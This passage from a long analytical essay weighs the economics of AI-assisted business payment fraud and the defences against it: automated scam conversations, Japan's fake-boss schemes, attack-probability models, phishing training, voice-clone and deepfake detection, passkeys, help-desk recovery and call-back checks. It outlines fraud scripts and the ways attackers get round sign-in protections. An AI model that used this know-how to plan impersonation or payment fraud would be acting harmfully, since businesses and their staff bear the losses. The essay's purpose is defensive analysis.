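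**Automated conversation.** Suppose one recipient in 1,000 would pay, one in 50 replies, and each reply leads to an hour of correspondence. A full-time worker can then handle the replies to about 100,000 opening emails a year, however little those emails cost. Each success takes 20 conversations, which cost $109 in labour at the low wage and $691 at the high one, plus $40 for the emails. If software held the conversations for $1 each, they would cost $20. The smallest worthwhile gain, before cash-out costs, would fall from $149 to $60 for the low-wage attacker and from $731 to $60 for the high-wage one, so criminals in rich countries would no longer be at a disadvantage.

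Automation would also weaken one countermeasure. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes software that poses as a victim and keeps scammers talking. Scammers put in more effort only as they come to believe the victim is real, so a convincing decoy wastes their labour. If the scammer is also a program, the decoy wastes only a little computing time, although it might still reveal which bank account the fraudster is using.

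**Fixed cash-out capacity.** Small firms become safer in this scenario. In the earlier example, a group deceived 200 companies a month but could cash out only the 20 largest payments, so it had no use for payments below about $90,000.

Attackers can hardly operate in a country where they have no bank accounts, because a request to pay a local supplier through a foreign bank looks odd. Accounts are evidently for sale in Japan, where police made 4,362 arrests for trafficking them in 2024, according to The Japan Times (2025). That was 3.5 times the number in 2011, though the rise may partly reflect more policing.

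These scenarios can occur together. American losses on large business payments were flat up to 2025, which seems to fit the fixed cash-out capacity scenario best. For smaller thefts, which need less conspicuous accounts, cheap attempts and automated conversation probably matter more.

### Small groups of victims

Carlini and colleagues explain why criminals used to ignore small groups of potential victims. In their model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers concentrate on popular programs. Language models reduce the development cost, which makes less popular programs worth attacking.

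The researchers tested this on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. A model reported security flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, more than they thought an attacker could recover at 2025 prices, but they expect cheaper models to change that. They also argue that unreliable models are good enough for crime, because an attacker whose software fails in 10% of cases loses only 10% of the value.

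The same reasoning applies to impersonation. Suppose a fraudster targets 500 dental practices in a small country with its own language and billing customs. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and nets $3,000, approaching all of them brings in $1,500 on average. A fraudster who pays $5,000 for a translator and for research into how dentists pay their bills loses money. If software does that work for $200 and the emails cost $20, the expected profit is $1,280. Most campaigns of this size would still bring in nothing, so the fraudster would need dozens of similar groups for a steady income.

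Carlini and colleagues also translated 1,000 of the Enron documents into ten languages and searched them for passwords with a conventional tool and a language model. The conventional tool found over 300 in English but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The number the language model found varied by no more than 6% between languages, so a stolen mailbox in Bengali is now about as easy to search as one in English.

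Criminals also recruit and trade across borders. Hughes and colleagues suggest that better translation could open up the markets for criminal labour and services, which are still largely divided by language. A group could then hire helpers in a country whose language none of its members speaks.

### Is Japan an early case?

If language barriers used to protect people, fraud should now be growing faster outside the English-speaking world. The spam study can't test this because most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). There is some evidence from Japan. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on phishing aimed at senior people, cites earlier work that attributes a sharp rise in attacks on Japanese users partly to AI's improved language skills.

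The Japanese warning leaflet *そのメール、本当に「社長」からですか？* ("Is that email really from the 'president'?", 2026) says emails impersonating company heads and mayors have increased nationwide since about December 2025. In its example, the "president" asks an employee to create a group on the messaging app Line and send back the joining code. In the group, he asks for the company's account number and then orders an urgent transfer. The script mentions no invoice or supplier, so once it has been translated, attackers can send it to any organisation in the country.

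The victims include modest organisations. The Tokyo Reporter's *Fake boss on Line swindles Shizuoka care worker out of ¥53.9 million* (2026) describes the loss of about $340,000 by an employee of a nursing-care facility. *'Voice phishing' scammers siphon ¥1.3 billion from over 30 companies nationwide* (2026), from the same publication, describes thefts from corporate bank accounts through automated phone calls, all since the previous month. The average loss was at most about ¥43 million ($270,000) per company.

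Those thefts equal more than half of what criminals stole from Japanese companies through online banking in the first half of 2025. That total, ¥2.275 billion, was already twice the figure for all of 2024, according to Trend Micro's *警察庁「2025年上半期国内サイバー犯罪レポート」で法人組織が押さえておくべきポイントは?* (2025), a summary of police figures. In the voice-phishing method the summary describes, a caller claims to be from the company's bank, asks for an email address, and then sends a phishing message to it.

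Losses from all internet-enabled fraud in Japan rose 45% in the first half of 2026, to ¥176 billion ($1.1 billion), according to MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026). That total covers far more than insider-style attacks. None of these reports establishes that the criminals used AI, and an automated call may just be a recording. Japan's experience fits the language explanation, but a few organised gangs with good local bank accounts could produce the same figures.

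### What more attempts do to one firm

If each attempt on the manufacturer has a 0.1% chance of success, then with 50 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 1,000 attempts, it is about 63%, almost 13 times as high, even though the firm's staff are no more careless than before.

That calculation treats attempts as independent of one another. Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that highly scaled attacks on a given target today typically all fail or all succeed, because they repeat the same technique. If the accounts team phones every supplier that announces new bank details to confirm the change, the thousandth false announcement will fail for the same reason as the first.

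Differences between firms have a similar effect. Suppose one firm in ten has weak checks that an attempt gets past 1% of the time, and attempts on the other firms never succeed. The average chance of success is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts on each firm would compromise about 10% of firms, rather than the 63% expected if every firm had the same 0.1% chance. Making the attempts faster would only compromise the weak firms sooner.

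Lohn's concern is that AI agents could make each attempt different. His formula for the chance of at least one breach is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where p is the chance that one defence fails, n is the number of defences and N is the number of independent attempts. The manufacturer's 0.1% could represent three checks that each fail one time in ten. A fourth such check would cut the risk from 1,000 attempts to about 10%, and a fifth would cut it to 1%. Lohn concludes that a few more defences, or slightly better ones, can make up for an exponential increase in attempts.

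This works only if the checks fail independently. A clerk who believes the finance director is on the phone may skip the call-back check and persuade a colleague to approve the payment, so one convincing deception can defeat three checks.

Attackers who learn from failure are more dangerous. Lohn also considers an attacker who can always get past a defence after getting past it once. The average number of failures before breaking all n defences is then n(1 − p)/p. For the manufacturer that is 27 failures, whereas attackers who learn nothing need about 1,000 attempts on average. Scattered Spider's callers did something similar when they phoned help desks repeatedly to find out what a reset required.

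Each failed attempt also gives the firm a chance to detect the attacker. If staff detect 5% of failed attempts, and a detection ends the campaign, a learning attacker has about a 25% chance of getting through 27 failures undetected. With ten such attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If staff detect 20% of failed attempts, that chance falls to about 2%.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers who learn from their attempts face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. The chance that any attacker succeeds is below 5%, and doubling either the number of defences, their strength or the detection rate cuts it to about one in 100 million. The formula assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, and that the defender repairs every broken defence after a detection. A firm with 400 staff is unlikely to have 15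 independent checks on a payment, so its detection rate matters more.

### Rivals and warier victims

The firm's 1,000 attempts would come from many criminals competing for the same money. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in open waters. No phisher can keep others away from the victims, so newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher earns no more than in another available job. In the model, each stolen dollar reduces the money available to phishers by at least a dollar, and possibly more, because victims who have lost some money guard the rest more carefully.

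If automation makes phishing cheaper, the first phishers to adopt it profit for a while. Then their rivals adopt it too, total effort rises, and the pool of money available to steal shrinks further. Herley and Florêncio conclude that cheaper phishing lowers the total amount stolen, and that a growing volume of phishing is a sign that phishers are failing.

Whether cheaper attacks raise or lower the total stolen depends on how heavily criminals already exploit the pool they steal from. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that each unit of effort earns 10 minus the total effort. If a unit of effort costs 4, criminals keep joining until total effort reaches 6, and they steal 24 in total. If the cost falls to 1, effort rises to 9 and they steal only 9. But if the cost starts at 8 and falls to 4, effort rises from 2 to 6 and the total stolen rises from 16 to 24.

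Mass phishing may well have passed its peak by 2008, but payment fraud against companies probably hasn't peaked yet. The FBI received fewer than 25,000 business email compromise complaints in 2025, and the US has millions of businesses. Cheaper attempts could therefore still increase total losses for some years, until call-back checks become routine.

Rival groups would also compete for the same scarce money mules to cash out, bidding up their price. Falling impersonation costs could then benefit the people who control bank accounts more than the impostors.

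Criminals may keep attacking even when they lose money. Herley and Florêncio note that people stay in losing businesses when they are gambling on a lucky break or have poor information, and that exaggerated accounts of easy money attract new entrants. Stories about effortless AI fraud could have this effect, and a company might then face many more attempts from people who are mostly losing money.

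### Signs to watch for

The scenarios should leave different traces:

- If attempts are simply getting cheaper, small organisations that have never received a false payment request will start getting them, and complaints will grow faster than total losses. The 2025 BEC figures showed this pattern, but only for one year.
- If profiling is improving, each firm will get fewer false requests, but more of them will reach the right clerk shortly before a genuine payment is due.
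- If software is holding the conversations, impostors will answer within seconds at any hour, and scam operations will employ fewer people to build trust.
- If cash-out is the limit, mules' commissions will rise, access to company mailboxes will get cheaper, and the average diverted payment will grow.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages posted on Reddit, found that scams that begin by getting the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became widely available at about the same time, but the researchers could not tell which messages AI had written. More than 95% of the scams resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure, so counting identical messages would miss most campaigns.

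Total phishing volume is a poor guide to which scenario is happening, because higher volume could mean cheaper attempts, automated conversations or desperate competition among attackers. *Engineered Persuasion* cites industry reports of historically high volumes in early 2025, but notes that such reports measure phishing in different ways. A better measure would be the number of false payment requests per company and the share that led to a payment, broken down by language and company size. Companies seldom report the requests they reject, so email providers and banks would have to do much of the counting.

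## Does it still pay to detect the fake?

Cheap impersonation makes it more useful to recognise false requests, because there are more of them. It also makes them harder to recognise. Whether a firm should pay for training or detection software depends on a simple sum:

net benefit = expected loss avoided − purchase price − cost of honest staff's time

The expected annual loss is the average number of successful attacks a year multiplied by the average loss from each. In the earlier example, the manufacturer with 400 staff faces 50 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If each successful attack costs the company $123,000, the mean BEC loss in the FBI's 2025 figures, its expected loss is $6,150 a year. A defence that costs more than that each year costs more than it saves in payment fraud, even if it works perfectly.

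### Honest staff's time

Buyers easily forget the last term of the sum. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often being rational, because the advice takes more of their time than the attacks would. Following it is worthwhile only if

cost of following the advice < Δp · H

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Herley took phishing to catch 0.37% of US internet users a year and to cost each victim ten hours of clearing up, an average of 2.2 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Even if phishing were now ten times as common, the advice would still cost 16 times more than the harm.

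Such advice looks sensible because the people who give it describe the worst case. At a rate of 0.37%, the worst case is 270 times as bad as the average case. The $25.6 million Arup loss that a salesman might mention is more than 4,000 times the manufacturer's expected annual loss.

Herley was writing about individuals, whose banks refunded most losses. A company usually bears its own losses and also pays for its employees' time, so it can weigh one against the other. Its employees have less reason to do so, because a clerk who checks carefully falls behind with the invoices while the employer gets the benefit. Staff may therefore skip checks that are worth making.

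Detection also raises the attacker's costs. A defence that stops a share s of the attempts that would have succeeded multiplies the cost per successful compromise by 1/(1 − s). In the phishing model of Heiding and colleagues, a low-wage attacker using software spent about $11 per success, excluding cash-out. Stopping 10% of successes raises that to about $12, and stopping half raises it to $22. The defence would have to stop about 95% to bring the cost back to the $215 or so that the same attacker spent working by hand. Most forms of detection therefore help the firm that uses them but do little to discourage the attacker.

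### Phishing training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked on a simulated phishing link immediately saw training material. This was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or specific to the email they had clicked on. People in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error page.

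Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower after adjustment for differences such as which emails people received. The choice of email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once.

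Staff also had to take a yearly security course, and those who had taken it recently clicked as often as those who had taken it long before. This comparison could miss a benefit that never wears off. But Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which gains on security quizzes disappeared within months, so recent trainees should have clicked less often if the course worked.

One reason for the weak results is that people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails. Ho and colleagues suspect that the exercise taught them something, because people who completed the page of tips did not improve. If completing training were only a sign of a careful person, both groups should have done better. This is not conclusive,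 because answering every question takes more effort than clicking a button at the bottom of a page, so the interactive exercise may have been better at picking out careful people.

Other studies have found larger benefits, but many were done in laboratories, where volunteers may spend several minutes on the training. Some workplace studies also saw click rates fall over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so the later emails may just have been less tempting. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked did not make them more resilient and could make them more susceptible. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement. But according to Ho and colleagues, employees who only received emails warning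 of consequences for further mistakes did just as well, which suggests most of the benefit came from the reminder.

For the manufacturer, an hour of training a year for 400 people at $40 an hour costs $16,000 before course fees. That is 2.6 times its expected annual loss from false payment requests. Training might also prevent other attacks. If the firm also has a 1% chance each year of a ransomware attack costing $2 million, its total expected loss is about $26,000 a year. If training reduced that loss by 9.5%, it would save about $2,500. The total expected loss would have to reach $168,000 a year for the training to pay for itself. Even with 1,000 false payment requests a year at the same odds, the expected payment loss would be only $123,000.

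This credits the training with more benefit than the annual course at UC San Diego Health showed, which had no measurable effect on clicks. If a regulator or insurer requires training anyway, the firm should probably buy the shortest course it will accept.

Training only the people who can move money is much better value. Herley recommended aiming education at the people most at risk. If the accounts team has six members, an hour of training for each costs $240 in total, which is worthwhile if it cuts the expected payment loss by 4%. The firm should choose these people by their job, because past behaviour is a poor guide to who will be fooled. At UC San Diego Health, hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven simulated phishing emails clicked on the eighth.

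### Can people recognise a cloned voice or a false face?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested 604 listeners in two groups. One group judged whether pairs of recordings had the same speaker, and mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time. The other group judged whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones, but also labelled 32.6% of the real voices as AI.

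The recordings averaged only about five seconds. People did better with longer and unscripted ones, so they might do better on a phone call lasting several minutes. But a false-alarm rate of a third is too high for everyday use. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice, listeners this accurate would suspect about 5,400 genuine callers for every clone they caught.

The listeners in Tang and Groh's experiment were harder to fool and rejected 41% of the clones. But they also rejected 31% of the genuine pairs, so a clone was only about 1.3 times as likely as the real person to sound wrong to them. A real person can also sound different because of a cold or a bad line.

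Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people have a much firmer impression of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool someone who knows the speaker. A clerk who talks to the finance director every day might well notice a clone, but an agent at an outsourced help desk does not have that familiarity with callers.

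Familiarity didn't help people recognise fake video. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they watched silent clips of public figures. Viewers accepted 26.7% of the manipulated clips as genuine, and 31.9% when the person was familiar, but they identified real human look-alikes 95% of the time. The brain and eye recordings did not differ between real and manipulated videos, so viewers apparently had no unconscious suspicion that better training could make conscious.

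These results may not carry over to a work call. Many of the fakes came from an existing research collection and are probably worse than current ones. Viewers could take as long as they liked and knew they had to judge whether the clips were genuine, whereas nobody had asked the Arup employee to look for a fake. On the other hand, knowing how a colleague behaves in meetings may help more than recognising a celebrity.

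A fraudulent applicant may use a photograph of a person who doesn't exist. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary people recognised only about 30% of synthetic faces, worse than guessing. "Super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, managed 41%. About five minutes of training improved both groups by a similar amount and lifted the super-recognisers above chance. But the training taught them to look for flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and newer software may not make those mistakes. Viewing conditions also matter. Participants in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* saw faces at a reasonable size and could not use mobile phones, while a manager may glance at an applicant's photograph on a small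 screen.

A clerk may also learn more from considering whether a request makes sense than from asking whether the voice is artificial. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 people listened to 16 openings of scam calls, half spoken by humans and half by AI, and classified only 37.5% correctly. Most listeners mislabelled five of the eight human recordings and six of the eight AI ones. The sample is tiny, and the human recordings came from two speakers. But the human speakers were reading scam scripts too, so a listener who correctly recognised a human voice would still have been talking to a fraudster.

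### Software that recognises synthetic speech

Detection software learns from examples, so its accuracy depends on which fakes its developers collected. In *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026) tested leading detectors on audio from 352 fraudulent videos, mostly scam advertisements, and 590 genuine clips. Detectors trained on standard research collections did badly. Adding noise and compression to the training recordings helped a little, while adding recordings from real frauds helped a great deal. A detector from a supplier that sees new attacks every week might therefore be useful, but one that the firm buys once and never updates will soon be out of date.

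Published error rates also make detectors look better than they are. A detector gives each recording a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for raising an alarm. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. They can find that cut-off because they know which recordings are fake, but a company doesn't know this about the recordings it has to check.

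Schäfer and Steinebach's *Reality Check* tested five detectors with cut-offs chosen in advance. One of the best had an equal error rate of 7% on a standard test, 11% on an older collection of social media recordings and 38% on a newer one. With the cut-off set at a 50% probability, this detector and two others labelled every recording genuine when tested on whole recordings from the newer collection.

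*Perturbed Public Voices (P2V)* (Gao, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) also found that detectors trained on current research datasets lost 43% of their performance on more realistic fakes. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a sharp drop in detector performance on recordings in 14 languages from seven online platforms. This is a problem for firms in countries that language barriers used to protect.

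Commercial detectors are probably better than free ones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting a commercial detector, reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors were right 48% to 63% of the time on current voice clones, where guessing would be right half the time. The seller has an interest in dismissing free alternatives, but the academic results support the claim. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), another paper on the same product, cites a test of eight commercial audio detectors in which the best classified 89% of 2024 recordings correctly.

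Even 89% accuracy is too low for screening every call. If the manufacturer's staff took 100,000 calls a year and errors were equally likely for real and fake voices, the detector would raise about 11,000 false alarms. It would also have to work during the call, and Barrington and colleagues note that most detection technology works after the fact.

A detector is also worth little to the firm. If a tenth of its expected payment loss came from cloned voices, a perfect detector would save it $615 a year. A large company that estimated a one in 200 chance each year of losing $25.6 million, the amount Arup lost, could justify spending up to $128,000 a year on a perfect detector.

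### One fraud in 100,000 messages

Language models can also look for suspicious emails. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. A detector with a 15% rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 18 right.

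The false-alarm rate matters because fraud is rare. Suppose one message in 100,000 is a fraud, and a detector catches 97% of frauds but wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. Among 100,000 messages, it will flag about 1,000 honest ones and, almost certainly, the one fraud. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the detector classifies about 99% of messages correctly.

Suppose the manufacturer handles 5 million emails a year, or 50 per employee per working day. If one in 100,000 is fraudulent, that gives the 50 attempts assumed earlier. Catching 97% of them avoids about $6,000 in expected losses. The results below assume that an employee paid $40 an hour takes two minutes to check each alarm, and they exclude the price of the software.

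| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Staff time | Cost of staff time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 750,000 | 25,000 hours | $1 million | −$994,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 1,667 hours | $66,700 | −$60,700 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 167 hours | $6,700 | −$700 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 17 hours | $670 | $5,300 |

The detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,100. To show that a product is this good, a supplier would need to test it on thousands of ordinary business emails, preferably the customer's own.

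Detection becomes more worthwhile as attacks increase. If cheap impersonation raised the number of frauds from 50 to 1,000 a year, the same detector would avoid about $119,000 in expected losses, more than the $66,700 of staff time it would use at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector that costs more than it saves today could therefore be worth buying in a few years, even if it doesn't improve.

Osterman Research's *The (Higher) Business Cost of Phishing* (2026) estimates that handling phishing costs $51,948 per security analyst, 13.6% more than in 2022. This estimate needs care because IRONSCALES, which sells phishing protection, commissioned the report, and the figure comes from a survey of 128 IT and security professionals at medium and large organisations. US prices rose by about 10% between 2022 and 2025 alone, so most of the increase was probably inflation.

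The figure is also a cost of current practice, not what a new product would save. Osterman Research found that analysts handled each incident faster than before but spent more hours in total, as one would expect if they were getting more alarms. A firm should therefore ask how many hours a product would save its own analysts each week, and the manufacturer may not have any analysts.

### Where detection still pays

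Basic spam filters easily pass the test, because they save honest staff's time instead of using it. Herley allowed two seconds of a recipient's attention for each spam message that reaches an inbox. If a filter removes ten a day for each of the manufacturer's 400 employees, it saves about 556 hours a year, worth $22,000, which is several times the firm's expected loss from payment fraud. But the near-total failure of the university's filter in the Braunschweig trial suggests that a filter like this won't stop a well-written false invoice.

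Warnings work best when they are rare. Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about faulty security certificates had saved any user from harm. Almost all the warnings were false alarms, and people had learned to click through them. People will probably learn to ignore a banner on every email from outside the company too.

A warning that appears only when a clerk changes a supplier's bank details is much more likely to be about a real fraud. The manufacturer makes 60 genuine changes a year. If 25 of the 50 false requests reached the same screen, there would be 85 warnings, nearly a third of them about real frauds. At two minutes each, reading them would cost $113 a year. The clerk would also see the reminder in time to act on it, whereas annual training may come ten months too early. With so few cases, the firm could just as easily telephone the supplier about every change, without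 trying to detect anything.

Staff are better at raising the alarm as a group than at resisting every trick individually. Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that they kept reporting over long periods, and that the company could handle the extra work. If a fraudster emails 40 people at the manufacturer and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 98.5%. The firm can then delete the other copies and warn the rest of the staff. A fraudster can avoid this by writing only to the clerk who pays suppliers, but must first find out who that is.

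Reporting a fraudulent payment is valuable even after the money has gone. If a prompt report let banks freeze 58% of the money, as in the cases that the FBI's team handled in 2025, the manufacturer would recover about $71,000 of a $123,000 payment on average. At one successful attack every 20 years, that is worth about $3,600 a year, and it requires only a phone number on the wall and a minute's explanation. Threatening people who make mistakes could undo this benefit, because a clerk who fears for her job might wait a day in the hope that the payment was genuine.

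## Which defences keep their value when the fake is convincing?

An attacker who perfectly imitates the finance director still can't sign in with her security key, answer her telephone or open a bank account in a supplier's name. Defences that require one of these things work even if nobody suspects the caller. Few people would suspect the caller, since *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) puts average human accuracy at spotting deepfakes at about 55.5%, barely better than guessing.

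The measure of each defence is its net benefit, as it was for detection. The 400-person manufacturer's expected loss is $6,150 a year from false payment requests, plus $20,000 a year from ransomware if it has a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million attack.

### Keys that work only on the real site

When an employee sets up phishing-resistant sign-in, a device creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The employee keeps the private key, and the website keeps the public one. At each sign-in, the site sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature. The device signs only for the web address where the employee registered, so a counterfeit page gets nothing that would work on the real one. The usual form is the passkey, which can be stored on a phone, a laptop or a separate hardware key.

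Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two attacks on passkeys in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*. One uses a corrupted device that creates keys the attacker already knows. The other changes which certificates the victim's browser trusts, so that the browser accepts a false site as genuine. Both require tampering with the victim's equipment beforehand, which a persuasive message doesn't do on its own. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that passkeys' claimed resistance to phishing largely holds.

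Measured results from workplaces are encouraging but limited. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) reports a 12-week passkey deployment among 1,200 users with no account takeovers. That is only about 277 user-years, too few to rule out a rate of about 1% per user per year, which would mean four takeovers a year at the manufacturer. Help-desk tickets fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users per week. A similar fall would save the manufacturer about 2,500 tickets a year, worth $25,000 at $10 each. But the starting rate of one ticket a week for every eight employees seems high, so most firms would probably save less.

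Microsoft says multi-factor sign-in can block over 99% of identity-based attacks, but more than 97% of these attacks are attempts to guess passwords, according to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), which uses Microsoft's figures. Any second factor defeats most of those attempts. The remaining few per cent of attacks include the kinds a skilled impostor would use, and one of these can do more harm than a great many failed guesses.

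Setting up passkeys on existing devices might take half an hour per employee. For 400 people at $40 an hour, that would cost $8,000, or $1,600 a year over five years. Giving each person two hardware keys, at an assumed $30 apiece, would raise the yearly cost to $6,400.

### How many organisations use them

Survey figures for passkey adoption vary widely with the question asked. In FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 68% of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees said they were deploying or piloting passkeys for staff. Only 30% said passkeys were the method employees used most often, while 57% named a method that a phisher could still defeat. The alliance promotes passkeys, and its summary mentions "35% reductions in helpdesk costs", but the survey found that 35% of organisations that had begun a rollout saw fewer password-reset tickets. It did not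 measure how many fewer.

A different study, described in Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows*, found that 13% of organisations had deployed passkeys at scale. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025), which uses data from billions of sign-ins through the company's software rather than survey answers, found that use of phishing-resistant methods rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in a year. Most staff therefore probably still sign in with something they could read out to a caller.

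Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in protects 99.97% of user-device combinations inside the company. But few other firms can rewrite their own old software, and compatibility with old systems was the most common barrier in the FIDO Alliance survey.

As more firms adopt keys, attackers will turn to whatever the keys don't protect. Virtualization Review calculates that they already get round multi-factor sign-in ten times as often by stealing session tokens as by using fake sign-in pages. These tokens work like the session cookies described earlier. A key doesn't help once malware has copied the token from an employee's computer, so firms also need to control which computers can connect. Microsoft (2025) also lists device-code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on the genuine sign-in page and unknowingly approves the attacker's device. Firms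 that don't need this way of signing in can switch it off. Attackers can also get round a key by asking somebody to replace it.

### A help desk that doesn't rely on the caller's story

A help desk that registers a new device for an impostor gives them a valid credential for the employee's account. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) examines how services let people back in after they lose a second factor.

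Some procedures ask for evidence that an impostor can collect. For *Domijn* (2026), researchers phoned the help desks of domain registrars, the companies that register web addresses, posing as customers who had not received a password reset email. They knew only the customer's name, email address and domain name, and wanted to find out what information was enough to get into the account. One registrar offered no telephone support and asked for a copy of an identity document, proof of payment and an extract from the business register. Anyone can usually obtain a register extract, and a copy of an identity document may be forged. Proof of payment is stronger, because the registrar can compare it with its own records.

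The best answer for an employee is a spare key, registered in advance and kept somewhere safe, because nobody then has to judge a caller. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 41% of the organisations that were confident about recovery said they had employees register more than one credential or device. For everyone else, a sound procedure needs several features:

- The agent doesn't accept personal details as proof, since attackers gather them before they call.
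- The agent ends the call and rings the employee on a number already on file. Nobody can change that number and request a reset in the same week.
- The agent also contacts the employee's manager, who confirms the loss after speaking to the employee. The caller doesn't get to suggest which manager.
- Anyone who administers computer systems has to appear in person.
- The new device gets only basic access for the first day, and the system notifies the employee through every other channel it has.

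Any single step can fail. An attacker who has taken over the employee's phone number would receive the call, for example, but would still have to get past the manager. At the Co-op, the attackers began misusing the reset account after about an hour, when a one-day limit on new devices would still have been restricting them.

If the manufacturer handles 100 lost devices a year and the extra checks take half an hour of staff time each, they cost $2,000 a year. That is worth the money if it prevents a tenth of the expected ransomware loss. A less visible drawback is that employees who lose a phone on Saturday can't work fully until Monday. Outsourced agents have a reason to skip steps if their employer pays them to close tickets quickly. To guard against this, the manufacturer can set the software to block a reset until the manager has approved it, and occasionally call its own help desk to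 test the agents.

### Sixty telephone calls

A call-back check remains useful against a flawless fake voice because the clerk chooses the number, and the caller usually has no control over the supplier's switchboard. The incoming call is weaker evidence because, according to *BVI* (2026), a proposal for verifying callers' claims, the framework that telephone companies use to authenticate calls attests to the phone number and its assignment, but not to the organisation the caller claims to represent.

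A 15-minute call for each of the manufacturer's 60 genuine changes of bank details a year would take 15 hours in total and cost $600 at $40 an hour. If the calls would stop a $123,000 fraud, they are worth making when the yearly chance of one is at least 600/123,000, or about 0.5%. At the 5% chance estimated earlier, they would save an average of about $6,150 a year, roughly ten times their cost.

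Clerks sometimes skip the call, and some frauds are smaller than average. The table shows how high the yearly risk has to be for the $600 to be worth spending.

| Size of the loss | Calls stop every fraud | They stop 80% | They stop half | They stop 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 20% |
| $123,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| $1 million | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.3% |

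If the risk of fraud is 5% and the loss would be $123,000, the check pays for itself even if it stops only one fraud in five. At the same risk, a firm that never pays a supplier more than $15,000 roughly breaks even if the check stops 80% of frauds.

The rule is worth most when it has no exception for urgent requests or for requests from the chief executive. Clerks skip calls when a payment is urgent, and fraudsters claim urgency. If the clerk skipped only the six most urgent of the 60 calls, and half of the frauds were among those six requests, the firm would pay 90% of the cost for half of the protection. Skipping calls at random wouldn't change the break-even risk, because the cost and the protection would fall in proportion.

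False requests also need calls, so if 25 a year reach the clerk, the total cost rises to $850 and the break-even risk to 0.7%. If cheap impersonation raised that number to 500, the calls would cost $5,600 a year, but the expected loss would be $123,000 at the same odds per attempt.

The call-back check fails if the clerk uses a phone number from the message, or if an earlier false request changed the number on file. Changes to contact details therefore need the same call, as do payments to new payees. The Arup employee had no supplier to ring, but he could have rung the finance chief. Attackers may respond by taking over a supplier's phone lines or bribing one of its staff, but both take far more work per victim than an email.

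### A second approver and a short delay

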